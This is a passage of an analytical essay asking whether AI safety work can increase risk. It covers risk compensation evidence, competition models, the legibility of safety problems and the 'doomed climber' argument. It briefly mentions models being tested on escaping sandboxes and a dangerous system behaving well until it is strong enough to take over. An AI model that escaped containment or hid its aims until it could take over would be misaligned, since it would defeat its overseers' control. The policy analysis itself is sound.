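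Kent recommended having one team argue for safety and another look for a way for things to go wrong, as did Ord and colleagues. OpenAI does something similar when it has its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside their sandboxes. When a model succeeds, engineers can close the gap it found. Failure supports the safety case for the models tested, but a more capable successor might find a way out that they missed.

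## The case that precautions encourage more risk-taking

A safeguard can work as designed and still leave people no safer if they respond to it by taking more risk. Sagan thought managers did this before the *Challenger* disaster. Researchers have looked for this effect, called risk compensation, among drivers, cyclists and people wearing face masks, and some writers on AI expect companies to respond to better safety research in the same way.

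### How much extra risk cancels a precaution

The total risk from an activity is roughly the risk each time somebody does it, multiplied by the number of times. Suppose that a precaution removes a share e of the risk per use, and that people respond by increasing their use by a share g. The new total risk, as a multiple of the old one, is

(1 − e) × (1 + g)

The precaution does more harm than good only if this is greater than 1, which happens when g is greater than e/(1 − e).

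| Share of the risk per use that the precaution removes | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |
| 99% | 9,900% |

If a precaution halves the risk of each use of a technology, people cancel the benefit by using the technology twice as much. If it removes 90 percent of the risk, they have to use the technology ten times as much. Weak precautions are therefore much easier to cancel than strong ones, which is a problem for anyone defending measures that only partly work. People can also cancel a precaution by using the technology more dangerously. For example, a driver whose safety device halves the risk cancels the benefit by driving the same distance twice as dangerously.

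This arithmetic is illustrative, and adding risks together works only when they are small. Ten independent experiments that each have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster have an 89 percent chance of causing at least one.

False comfort makes the problem worse. Suppose people believe that the precaution removes a share b of the risk per use, and they increase their use until they think the total risk is back where it started. They will multiply their use by 1/(1 − b), so the true total risk changes by a factor of

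(1 − e)/(1 − b)

If their belief is correct, b equals e and the total risk is the same as it was without the precaution. But if they believe that a precaution removes 90 percent of the risk when it removes only 50 percent, the total risk is five times what it was without the precaution. If they believe that it removes 50 percent when it removes 90 percent, the total falls to a fifth of what it was. So people who compensate fully are safer when they underestimate a precaution than when they judge it correctly.

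Full compensation is an extreme assumption. In the example of false comfort, use would have to grow tenfold. But if use grew only half as much, to 5.5 times its former level, the total risk would still be 2.75 times as high as before.

Risk compensation can be reasonable. A driver with better brakes may drive faster and reasonably think that getting home sooner is worth a little danger. With an existential risk, however, the people who gain from taking more risk bear only a tiny part of the possible loss, so their willingness to take it does not show that it is worthwhile for everyone else.

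### Car safety rules

The best-known evidence comes from American roads. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention that criticises the idea of risk compensation, reports that the US government issued 29 safety standards for motor vehicles in 1968, covering features such as seat belts. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the required devices. In *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that these studies ignored how drivers would respond and the fact that some buyers would have chosen safer cars anyway.

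Peltzman concluded that these two effects had offset the benefit almost completely, so regulation had not reduced road deaths. His figures for the whole country over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but that more pedestrians had died and there had been more nonfatal accidents, as one would expect if protected drivers had become less careful. Their behaviour need not have changed dramatically. If deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the devices, the devices cut the risk by about 17 percent, and drivers could cancel that by becoming 20 percent more dangerous.

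Other researchers soon disputed his methods. Robertson argued in *Critical Analysis of Peltzman's Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that Peltzman had combined deaths he should have separated and had used poor proxies for what he wanted to measure. When Robertson accounted for whether cars or motorcycles were involved and removed the misleading measures from the same model, he found that regulation had reduced deaths, and he found no effect on pedestrians. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no evidence of compensation.

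Some evidence supported a weaker version of the theory. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers did compensate to some extent, but that the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh the response. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed the research and reported that most tests of car safety policies had found some compensation, but that these tests had relied on totals for whole countries or states. Such totals can show that pedestrian deaths rose after a rule took effect, but not whether the drivers with the new equipment caused those deaths.

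Peltzman later called his own study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. But he maintained that his critics accepted the basic theory and disagreed only about the size of the response in particular cases. That is true of Crandall and Graham, but less obviously true of Robertson and Garbacz, who found hardly any response.

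Seat-belt laws later provided a better test, because different states passed them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) combined yearly figures on belt use and road deaths from every US state. People may be more likely to wear belts where the roads are dangerous, which would make belts look less useful than they are, so Cohen and Einav corrected for this kind of influence. They found that wearing belts reduced road deaths overall, but by significantly less than the government's road safety agency had estimated.

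Careless driving could have explained the shortfall from the official estimate, so Cohen and Einav looked at deaths among people outside cars. A seat belt protects only the person wearing it, so if it also makes that person drive less carefully, more pedestrians and cyclists should die as belt use rises. They found no significant support for this prediction. The official estimate may instead have been too high.

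Drivers might take longer to compensate than the earlier data could show. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, by Anderson, Liang and Sabia, helps check this because it repeats the analysis with another 22 years of data, up to 2019, and newer statistical methods. It found that "primary" laws, which let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in vehicles. Weaker laws had smaller effects that depended on the statistical model. These figures already include the effect of any careless driving on deaths among people in vehicles.

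### Helmets, masks and racing cars

The evidence on cycle helmets is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study of police records, briefly reviews it. The paper cites one study which found that helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed, and another which found that men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet on. People who said they always wore helmets also reported more risky situations than people who said they never did, but this does not show that helmets made them reckless, because people who ride in dangerous places have more reason to buy one. A meta-analysis of many studies found that cyclists had benefited from helmets, and found only limited evidence of any negative effect.

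One experiment suggests that people can compensate without realising it. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told participants that they were wearing an eye-tracking device, which was attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although the helmet could not have protected them from anything in the experiment. If this result is right, a safeguard can make people feel safer about dangers it does not address. However, laboratory measures are very different from decisions about real dangers, and the effect of helmets on cyclists' injuries is better evidence about whether to wear one.

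Face masks produced a smaller version of the same response. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but that this offset the mask's protection only partly, if at all. The paper also distinguishes risk compensation from "risk homeostasis", the theory that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. The formula for false comfort assumes homeostasis, but the evidence on masks and seat belts suggests that people usually take on far less extra risk than they would need to return to that level.

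*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that safety changes had, on average, left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and they responded more strongly to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them than to other safety changes.

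In 2000 James Hedlund, an American road safety researcher, suggested four conditions for risk compensation. People have to know the safety measure is there, it has to affect them, they need a reason to change their behaviour, and they have to be free to do so. Racing drivers meet all four, and their reason is that going slightly faster can win a race. An airline passenger meets hardly any. Gamble and Walker's participants are a possible exception to the first condition, since they did not think of the helmet as protection.

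Complete compensation seems to be rare outside competitive settings. Studies of ordinary road users, cyclists and mask wearers mostly find that compensation is partial or too small to detect, and Peltzman's claim that it was nearly complete has not held up well. His study therefore doesn't prove that safety measures are useless. But these findings may not apply to laboratories and governments. Motorists can learn from accidents that they have been overconfident, whereas a developer guarding against extinction may never get that chance, and rivalry between developers may be more like a motor race than ordinary driving.

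### One developer with no rivals

Compensation can be complete, or more than complete, even when a developer has no competitors and understands the danger perfectly. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell modelled a single AI company that decides how capable a system to release. He assumed that the company wants to make this quantity as large as possible:

P × (C + k)

- P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.
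- C is the capability of the system, measured by how much the company benefits from it if there is no catastrophe.
- k is the value of life without the new system. A catastrophe has a value of zero, so k is positive if the company would rather have no AI than a catastrophe.

In his main example, the chance of survival is P = exp(−C/S), so it falls with capability, C, and rises with S, the amount of safety work done by people outside the company. As capability increases, the company's benefit from surviving grows at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The company stops where the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, it takes no risk.

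If k is zero, the chance of survival is always exp(−1), or about 37 percent, however much safety work people do, because the company turns all of it into extra capability. If k is positive, which Trammell thought more typical, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The left half of the table shows this for k = 1. The right half adds a limit of 3 on the capability the company can usefully reach.

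| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

In the first row the technology is so dangerous that the company leaves it alone, and everyone survives. With a little safety work, the company decides the risk is worth taking. Trammell compared this to flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

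The right half of the table shows why flying nevertheless became very safe. Once an airline has little to gain from flying more recklessly, it has little reason to offset further safety improvements by taking more risks, so the improvements make flying safer. Trammell thought the same reasoning explained the difference between ordinary drivers and those in NASCAR, the American stock car series. A small increase in speed is worth a great deal to a racing driver, and he considered the evidence for compensation especially strong in NASCAR.

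The model is simplified, and its most alarming results depend on benefits that grow without limit. Trammell thought that compensation is probably only partial in most cases, because real benefits are limited and because people take time to respond. In the meantime, the precaution makes them safer. He did not claim to know how large the effect would be for AI, but he suggested one possible case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes AI more reliable, and this may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

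One reader replied that compensation requires "meaningful restraint". Developers who are already going as fast as they can have no caution to give up, so safety work makes them safer. The reader did not think developers were holding back much at the time. Trammell largely agreed but thought there was a good chance this would change. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the change has begun. Such restraint is good in itself, but it means that a new safety technique could now lead a company to release something it would otherwise have held back.

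Trammell concluded from the model that, other things being equal, researchers should prefer to work on the safety of systems that companies are going to release anyway, rather than more powerful systems that companies are holding back only for fear of an accident. Researchers could also support a legal cap on capability, or tests that show an overconfident company how dangerous its system is. A cap works like the limit in the right half of the table, because it stops the company from using added safety to release a more capable system.

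### How competition absorbs a safety advance

A company with rivals may have to take more risk just to keep its place. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of this problem, which the research group Modeling Cooperation helped turn into an interactive tool. In the model, companies can at any given time build a more capable system by accepting less safety. A breakthrough in safety research improves this trade-off for all of them, so they can keep the same performance with less danger or get better performance at the old level of danger.

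For example, suppose two companies are each willing to accept a 4 percent chance of disaster, which allows them to build systems with a performance of 100. A breakthrough halves the danger at that level. If both stay at 100, the risk from each company falls to 2 percent. But one of them can now reach 120 by accepting the old 4 percent, and it will take customers from the other unless the other does the same. Once both have moved to 120, neither has an advantage and the risk from each is back to 4 percent. Both companies may have preferred that they both stay at 100, but either would have lost customers by staying there alone.

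Companies cannot trade all of a safety advance for more performance if they reach a level of performance that is extremely costly to exceed, which Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary. In the example, if nobody could get beyond a performance of 110, the companies would have to stop at a risk between 2 and 4 percent. Any further improvement in safety would then reduce the risk, because they could not trade it for performance.

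Oddly, safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already working at the boundary. Somewhat cautious companies can still become more reckless, which may cancel out a small improvement. Only an improvement large enough to take them to the boundary is guaranteed to make the outcome safer. This does not mean that people should want companies to be careless. A careless company gains more from the same improvement because it was taking much more risk to begin with.

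In the model, the breakthrough can leave everyone in more danger than before only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the chance of winning the competition depends on performance in one particular mathematical way. Modeling Cooperation considered these assumptions so restrictive that this result was "highly unlikely to apply in practice". This is more reassuring than Trammell's table, but the two do not really conflict, because the large increases in his table begin with a company that would not have released anything dangerous, and competing companies have usually released something already.

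Modeling Cooperation also admitted that its model leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement could encourage researchers to develop technologies that push the boundary outwards, which would give companies more room to compensate. It named the absence of regulation and harm to people outside the company as conditions that make compensation more likely. Governments can change both conditions.

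Related models suggest that helping every competitor at once is risky. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled companies that buy computing power (compute) and divide it between safety and performance. Cheaper compute lets them do more of both. Whether the result is safer depends on how quickly systems become harder to secure as they improve. In one of their cases, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. Cheaper compute then makes a disaster more likely if a 1 percent increase in performance lowers safety by more than 1 percent, and less likely if it lowers safety by less than that.

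Helping only one company can also backfire. In the model, a very large subsidy to a single company makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because the company gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. But a smaller subsidy may intensify the race. A subsidy usually helps if the company is much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often makes things worse if the company is only slightly more worried.

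The effect of extra resources may also depend on how much there is to win. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues analysed a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Giving each company more resources always made AGI arrive sooner, but it could make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market was above a certain size. Above that size, companies raced even though they expected reaching AGI to leave them worse off. All of these results come from mathematical models rather than observations of companies, and nobody has yet measured how much of the benefit of a real advance in AI safety has been lost to competition.

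### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, made a different argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He called a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. A model that helps people build biological weapons on request is a legible problem. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system if they can see that it has such a problem, but they may well release one with illegible problems.

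Dai argued that solving a visible problem can therefore do harm. Leaders delay release while the problem remains unsolved, which gives researchers time to work on the hidden ones. Solving it brings the release forward, so the hidden problems get less attention beforehand. Dai concluded that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. He thought it much better to make hidden problems visible, which he considered almost as good as solving them.

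Suppose, using invented figures, that if a company released its system today, hidden problems would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that research lowers this risk by 2 percentage points a year. The company will not release the system until someone solves a visible problem, which will take eight years. By then the hidden risk will be down to 4 percent. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in three years, the company will release the system when the hidden risk is still 14 percent, making a catastrophe more than three times as likely.

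But suppose the company will release the system in three years whatever happens, and the visible problem has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is still unsolved. The extra researchers then reduce the total risk from about 23 percent to 14 percent. Their work is therefore valuable when leaders would release the system without waiting for it, even though the same work is harmful when leaders do wait.

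Many of the replies to Dai doubted that leaders would wait. One reader pointed out that serious safety problems remained unsolved and that nobody powerful was moving to stop AI development. About a week after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another reader expected competitive pressure to lead companies to release a system even if someone showed them that it had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Dai answered that his argument could be restated to cover only the problems that do hold up a release. That keeps his argument consistent, but it then applies to much less safety work.

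His assumption looks somewhat more realistic now that OpenAI has held back a model. (How companies behave when safety becomes expensive is a separate question.)

Another reply was that much of the work on visible problems does not affect release dates. Dai had written in response to the news that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A reader expected Carlsmith to help write the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave. The reader argued that without his help, the company would release equally dangerous models just as soon, but with a worse document. This seems right for work of that kind. It also suggests a practical test, which is whether anyone would delay a release if the work were not done.

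The same reader argued that problems often become easier to solve once everyone can see them. Researchers can reproduce a visible problem in a test system and try solutions, which they cannot easily do with a danger nobody has observed. Dai acknowledged a related argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Dai's summary, researchers may have to learn to control today's models before they can solve the more obscure problem of supervising much more capable ones. Dai asked in reply whether there were even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

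Some readers distrusted the form of the argument, which is that people should not make something safer because others will respond badly. One reader noted that the standard answer to such claims is "good things are good". Dai replied that people who make AI more capable could say the same, since nearly everyone would eventually like a powerful AI that is also safe. He had a point, because anyone who objects to capability research on the grounds that others will misuse the results is also predicting how people will respond. But the two predictions may not be equally likely to come true, so each needs its own evidence.

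The reader who raised this objection had a different worry about visible problems, which was that the usual solutions make the hidden ones worse. The main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reader did not explain the mechanism, but one possibility is that training a model to give answers people like also makes its remaining faults harder for people to notice. In that case the solution would do harm even if it did not bring the release forward by a single day. (Others have argued that a safer system may only fail later, when the consequences are greater.)

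Dai's remedy is less controversial than his warning. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he suggested that it might be more effective to convince decision-makers that important problems probably exist which neither they nor their advisers can see, so that they do not treat a list of solved problems as proof of safety. This addresses false comfort directly and lets people keep working on the visible problems. It will not help much if leaders take the warning seriously but cannot think of a way to act on it, since a company cannot test for a problem it cannot describe.

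### If a regulator controls the pace

Risk compensation is a choice that rules can restrict. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that decides how an AI company divides its compute. At first, the company uses 50 percent to develop stronger models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. It takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate programming to one that outperforms the top human experts, and the model assumes a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

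The regulator then moves compute from customers to safety research. Most of the extra safety work comes early, when it can protect against more of the danger ahead. Over the 18 months, customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise have received. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If it starts at 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent.

This is a large benefit from a partial precaution, but it is not evidence that companies would refrain from compensating. The regulator sets the shares, and the company reaches each new level of capability on the same date as before, so it cannot respond to the safety research by moving faster. The percentages also come from assumptions about a possible future and are not estimates of the real risk.

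We can still use the result to estimate how much extra risk-taking would cancel the benefit. Because the risks are large, we have to compare what Gan calls cumulative hazard, the total danger added up over time. If this total is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A fall from 75 to 51 percent reduces H from about 1.39 to 0.71, and a fall from 25 to 14 percent reduces it from about 0.29 to 0.15. In both cases the safety research removes roughly half of the hazard, so a company free to choose its own pace would have to almost double the remaining hazard before people were worse off.

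Gan's model weakens the claim that better safety must be self-defeating, since a regulator that controls the pace of development can preserve the benefit. It gives no reason to expect an unregulated company to do the same. Compensation could also occur under regulation, because some safety research makes AI more capable. Gan notes that inspectors can tell whether a company is using its computers to train a model or to serve customers, but find it harder to distinguish safety research from capability research. A company could therefore provide all the safety compute the regulator asked for and use some of it to speed up development.

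## The case that better safety postpones failure until it does more harm

A safety measure might do harm even if nobody takes more risk because of it. It could delay a failure without preventing it, and if the technology grows more powerful in the meantime, the failure will be worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne made this argument about artificial intelligence in *AI Safety* (2024), which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025. They assumed that AI threatens humanity, and argued that some of the work meant to reduce the danger may therefore be increasing it. They admitted that this sounds highly implausible, and challenged readers to say which premise is false.

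### The doomed climber

Suppose someone watching a woman start a rock climb is certain that she will fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from eventually falling. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her. Cappelen and colleagues think it would clearly be wrong to give her the chalk.

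They suspect that AI safety measures are like the chalk. Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

1. *Certain failure.* A safety failure will occur.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. *Common decency.* People should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

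It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues call this the "non-deterministic" version because it allows luck to affect how bad a fall is. There might be spikes or pillows on the ground, so a high fall could turn out better than a low one, and the argument needs only that higher falls are worse on average. It still assumes that the climber is certain to fall.

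In a footnote, they suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. This threshold makes the first premise a strong claim. It also fits the climber example badly, because they define the climber's failure as a fall that kills her, so a fall from four feet would not count.

They do not object to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous over time, and checklists for aircraft maintenance do not obviously make later crashes worse, so the second and third premises do not easily apply to these cases. They allow that checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and so to deadlier crashes, but they think the benefits of air travel outweigh this. They would be more troubled if airlines were moving towards vehicles carrying millions of people. They leave the question of nuclear safety open, because one accident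 might set off others.

Surgery differs from AI in another way, which they do not discuss. The danger from dirty instruments is over once the patient has recovered, so delaying an infection for long enough is the same as preventing it. The climber is never out of danger, because by assumption she never reaches the top.

### When delay helps

A simple model shows how much depends on whether the danger ends. It is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Failure happens at a yearly rate h. It would do harm D if it happened today, and this potential harm grows at a yearly rate k as the technology becomes more powerful. The danger ends for good at a yearly rate s, perhaps because researchers find a lasting solution. The chance that neither has happened after t years is exp(−(h + s)t), and a failure at that point does harm D × exp(kt). Adding up the possibilities over all future years gives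 an expected harm of

hD/(h + s − k)

provided that h + s is greater than k.

Suppose k is 0.2 and the danger never ends, so s is zero. A safety measure that cuts h from 0.5 to 0.3 then raises the expected harm from 1.67D to 3D, because failure is still certain but tends to come later. If s is instead 0.3, the same measure lowers the expected harm from 0.83D to 0.75D. Late failures are just as bad, but there is a good chance that the danger will end before one happens.

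In this model, safety helps exactly when s is greater than k. If they are equal, the expected harm is D no matter how often the technology fails. The dispute therefore depends on whether delay eventually leads to safety, and how quickly. Bostrom's case for buying time assumed that better defences would eventually arrive, whereas the climber argument assumes they never will.

The formula also lets harm grow forever. Cappelen and colleagues think this may be realistic for AI, because a sufficiently powerful system could do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people for eternity. They accept that if harm has a maximum, their argument applies only until a failure might reach it. The table shows the expected harm if the harm from a failure stops growing at ten times its present level, with k still at 0.2.

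| Yearly failure rate, h | Danger never ends (s = 0) | s = 0.05 | s = 0.3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.65D | 1.42D | 0.83D |
| 0.3 | 2.37D | 1.80D | 0.75D |
| 0.1 | 5.32D | 2.74D | 0.48D |
| 0.05 | 7.16D | 2.66D | 0.30D |
| 0.01 | 9.33D | 1.12D | 0.07D |

When s is 0.05, cutting the failure rate from 0.5 to 0.1 nearly doubles the expected harm, but cutting it to 0.01 leaves people better off than they were at the start. This is awkward for anyone who defends precautions that only partly work, because in this example a moderately good one is worse than none. But people may have to develop moderately good precautions before they can develop excellent ones, and the model leaves that benefit out.

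If the potential harm can't grow any further, for example because any failure would already kill everyone, greater safety helps whenever s is above zero. Even if s is zero, a delay lets people live longer before the disaster, a benefit the model ignores. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2025), a later paper by two of the same philosophers and Simon Goldstein, accepts that if humanity is doomed, it should try to postpone the end.

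### Whether safety can outpace danger

Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain. In the 2024 paper, Cappelen and colleagues point out that an optimist has to claim that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Expecting fewer disasters is not enough, because a rarer disaster tends to come later and so does more harm. If there is no limit to the harm AI could do, safety has to become almost perfect. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it will.

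They call one of these "bottlenecking". Every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power, which limits how reliable the measure can be. Adding more measures may not remove the limit. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that AI safety techniques may be prone to common-cause failures.

Bottlenecking is a good reason to expect some risk to remain, but a small remaining risk makes failure certain only if it lasts forever. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of failure is about 5 percent over fifty years and 63 percent over a thousand. If people can keep reducing the risk, failure may never happen. If the risk is 1 percent a year for the first decade and halves each decade after that, the chance of ever failing is about 18 percent. Bottlenecking implies that the risk will stop falling at some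 level, but Cappelen and colleagues do not estimate that level.

The "perfection barrier" is the idea that safety needs precision and damage does not. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye is harder again. A powerful system acting at random, by contrast, will do plenty of damage. This is a fair point about damage in general, but survival may be a larger target than the analogy suggests. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that AI systems do not have to be moral saints for humanity to survive. They only have to lack any goal that leads them to destroy it. (The three still expected this to be difficult, because AI systems and people would compete for resources and control.)

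Cappelen and colleagues use the idea of "equilibrium fluctuation" to challenge optimism about using increasingly powerful AI to improve safety. If AI's power to protect and its power to harm are evenly matched, chance will sooner or later put harm ahead, and the later this happens, the worse the disaster will be. They compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where Luthor needs to get ahead only once.

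Their conclusion is right if safety and danger really are evenly matched. Suppose safety starts ten steps ahead, and its lead grows or shrinks by one step each year. If both changes are equally likely, danger is certain to catch up eventually. But if the lead grows in 60 percent of years, the chance that danger ever catches up is only about 2 percent. So this answer does not work against someone who expects safety to pull steadily ahead.

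Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that any such lead would last, because researchers who have made one system safe go on to build a more powerful one. Competition can offset a safety advance in a similar way. Their argument is probably a better one against optimism than the appeal to chance fluctuations, since it gives a reason for the lead to shrink.

### Limiting the damage

Some precautions make failures less harmful rather than less likely, as a net under a climber would. People who rely on such measures can accept that failure is certain, but they reject the premise that a later failure will be worse. Cappelen and colleagues object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, only if it speeds up the development of more powerful AI.

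They doubt that mitigation could cope with a final catastrophe. The people and equipment that limit damage are as fallible as those that prevent it. Undoing damage also takes more precision than causing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling them would take very delicate work. Some losses, such as deaths, are beyond repair. These are sound reasons not to depend on mitigation alone, but they don't justify going without it.

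Cappelen and colleagues also argue that mitigation could increase harm by making the time of failure more variable. If harm grows faster and faster, the extra damage from late failures outweighs the damage avoided when failures come early. With k at 0.2, a failure after ten years does 7.4 times today's harm, while an even chance of failure after five or fifteen years does 11.4 times today's harm on average. But if mitigation also halved the damage, that average would fall to 5.7. The effect is possible, but they give no reason to think it would usually be larger than the direct benefit.

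Near the end of the discussion, they concede that climbing with handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, even though any fall would start from higher up. The handles would make the climber less likely to fall, and she could grab them to slow herself down if she did. Some AI safeguards look more like handles than chalk. An isolated computing environment, for example, makes it harder for a model to cause trouble and limits what it can reach if it does.

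### Looking past the first failure

Cappelen and colleagues describe "holists", who accept that safety makes the first failure worse but think people should judge the whole course of events. The paper presents this view as an attack on the comparison premise. It seems better read as an attack on the getting-worse premise, since holists agree that AI will be more powerful when it first fails and deny only that this makes the world worse overall.

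One kind of holist expects people to learn from failure. A climber who breaks her ankle may learn more than one who is merely bruised, and researchers may likewise learn from a serious AI failure how to prevent the next. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety makes one climb worse, the same reasoning applies to every later climb. This is their weakest answer, because it assumes that one climb has no effect on the next, which this holist denies. They add, more convincingly, that people and organisations may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. They also consider someone who expects a more severe first failure, but not a milder one, to end all climbing forever. They find this view somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

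Other holists think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that for every benefit there is a competing danger, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. This is a reason to doubt whether the benefits outweigh the harm, but it does not show that the harm is greater.

The hardest case for them is one in which disaster is coming anyway. For example, a terrorist might plan to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village means that the first attack hits the town and kills fifteen times as many people, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unavoidable may still want to prevent the smaller disasters that would come before it.

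Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure of such a catastrophe, because a superintelligent AI might ignore people, much as people mostly ignore ants. This reply is sensible, but it weakens their position. If AI might ignore humanity, the danger might end without a further failure, and s would be above zero. They could still insist that some failure will kill 10,000 people first, but they would need a separate argument for that.

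They also suggest that preventing small disasters could make the final one happen sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more funding. This may well be true, but it is a different complaint from the one about the climber, which was that safety delayed the fall.

### Small failures as warnings

A small failure might prevent a large one by frightening people into action. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe an AI system capable of destroying a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody intervenes and companies keep developing AI. Some years later they build a system that gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the earlier system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned further development in time.

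They think only some accidents would lead to a ban. A tiny one would persuade nobody, while a very large one is less likely to happen and might kill everyone. AI would also have to be clearly to blame, and the accident couldn't be one that engineers could dismiss as preventable with a small adjustment. The precedents are mixed. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island made nuclear reactors harder to build. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has given them up. The three philosophers acknowledge that none of their examples has restrained a technology for a thousand years.

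If warnings work, s depends partly on the failures themselves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is one minor accident a year on average, and each has a 20 percent chance of leading people to end the danger for good. That adds 0.2 to s, and other causes add 0.1. With h at 0.5 and k at 0.2, the expected harm from a major failure is 0.83D. A safety measure that prevents 40 percent of both major and minor failures lowers h to 0.3, but it also lowers s to 0.22, and the expected harm rises to 0.94D. If it prevented only major failures, the expected harm would fall to 0.75D. (These figures leave out the harm from the minor accidents.)

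Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne therefore recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident into a ban on dangerous research. They suggest that people who favour this may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents over licences that prevent them. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be necessary. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply in *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics* (2025) that they do not support causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally relevant sense, but want to put more effort into what happens afterwards.

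Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies that profit from AI could call a small accident a technical glitch, while a nearly existential one might come too late. There may be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. People who did nothing to prevent an accident would also have trouble persuading others to act on it. Preventing minor accidents teaches researchers how to prevent major ones, so safety work can raise s as well as lower it.

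Sterri and Skjelbred would use public anger about rapid job losses to win support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that labour unrest has usually delayed automation rather than stopped it, and that unrest in one country has little influence on AI policy in another.

According to the original paper, a near miss could serve as the warning. If so, much of this difficulty disappears, because engineers can prevent the accident and publish what almost happened. An accident that kills nobody may also be enough to change some behaviour. OpenAI, for example, paused training after the Hugging Face hack, although a temporary pause at one company is far less than the lasting ban these philosophers have in mind.

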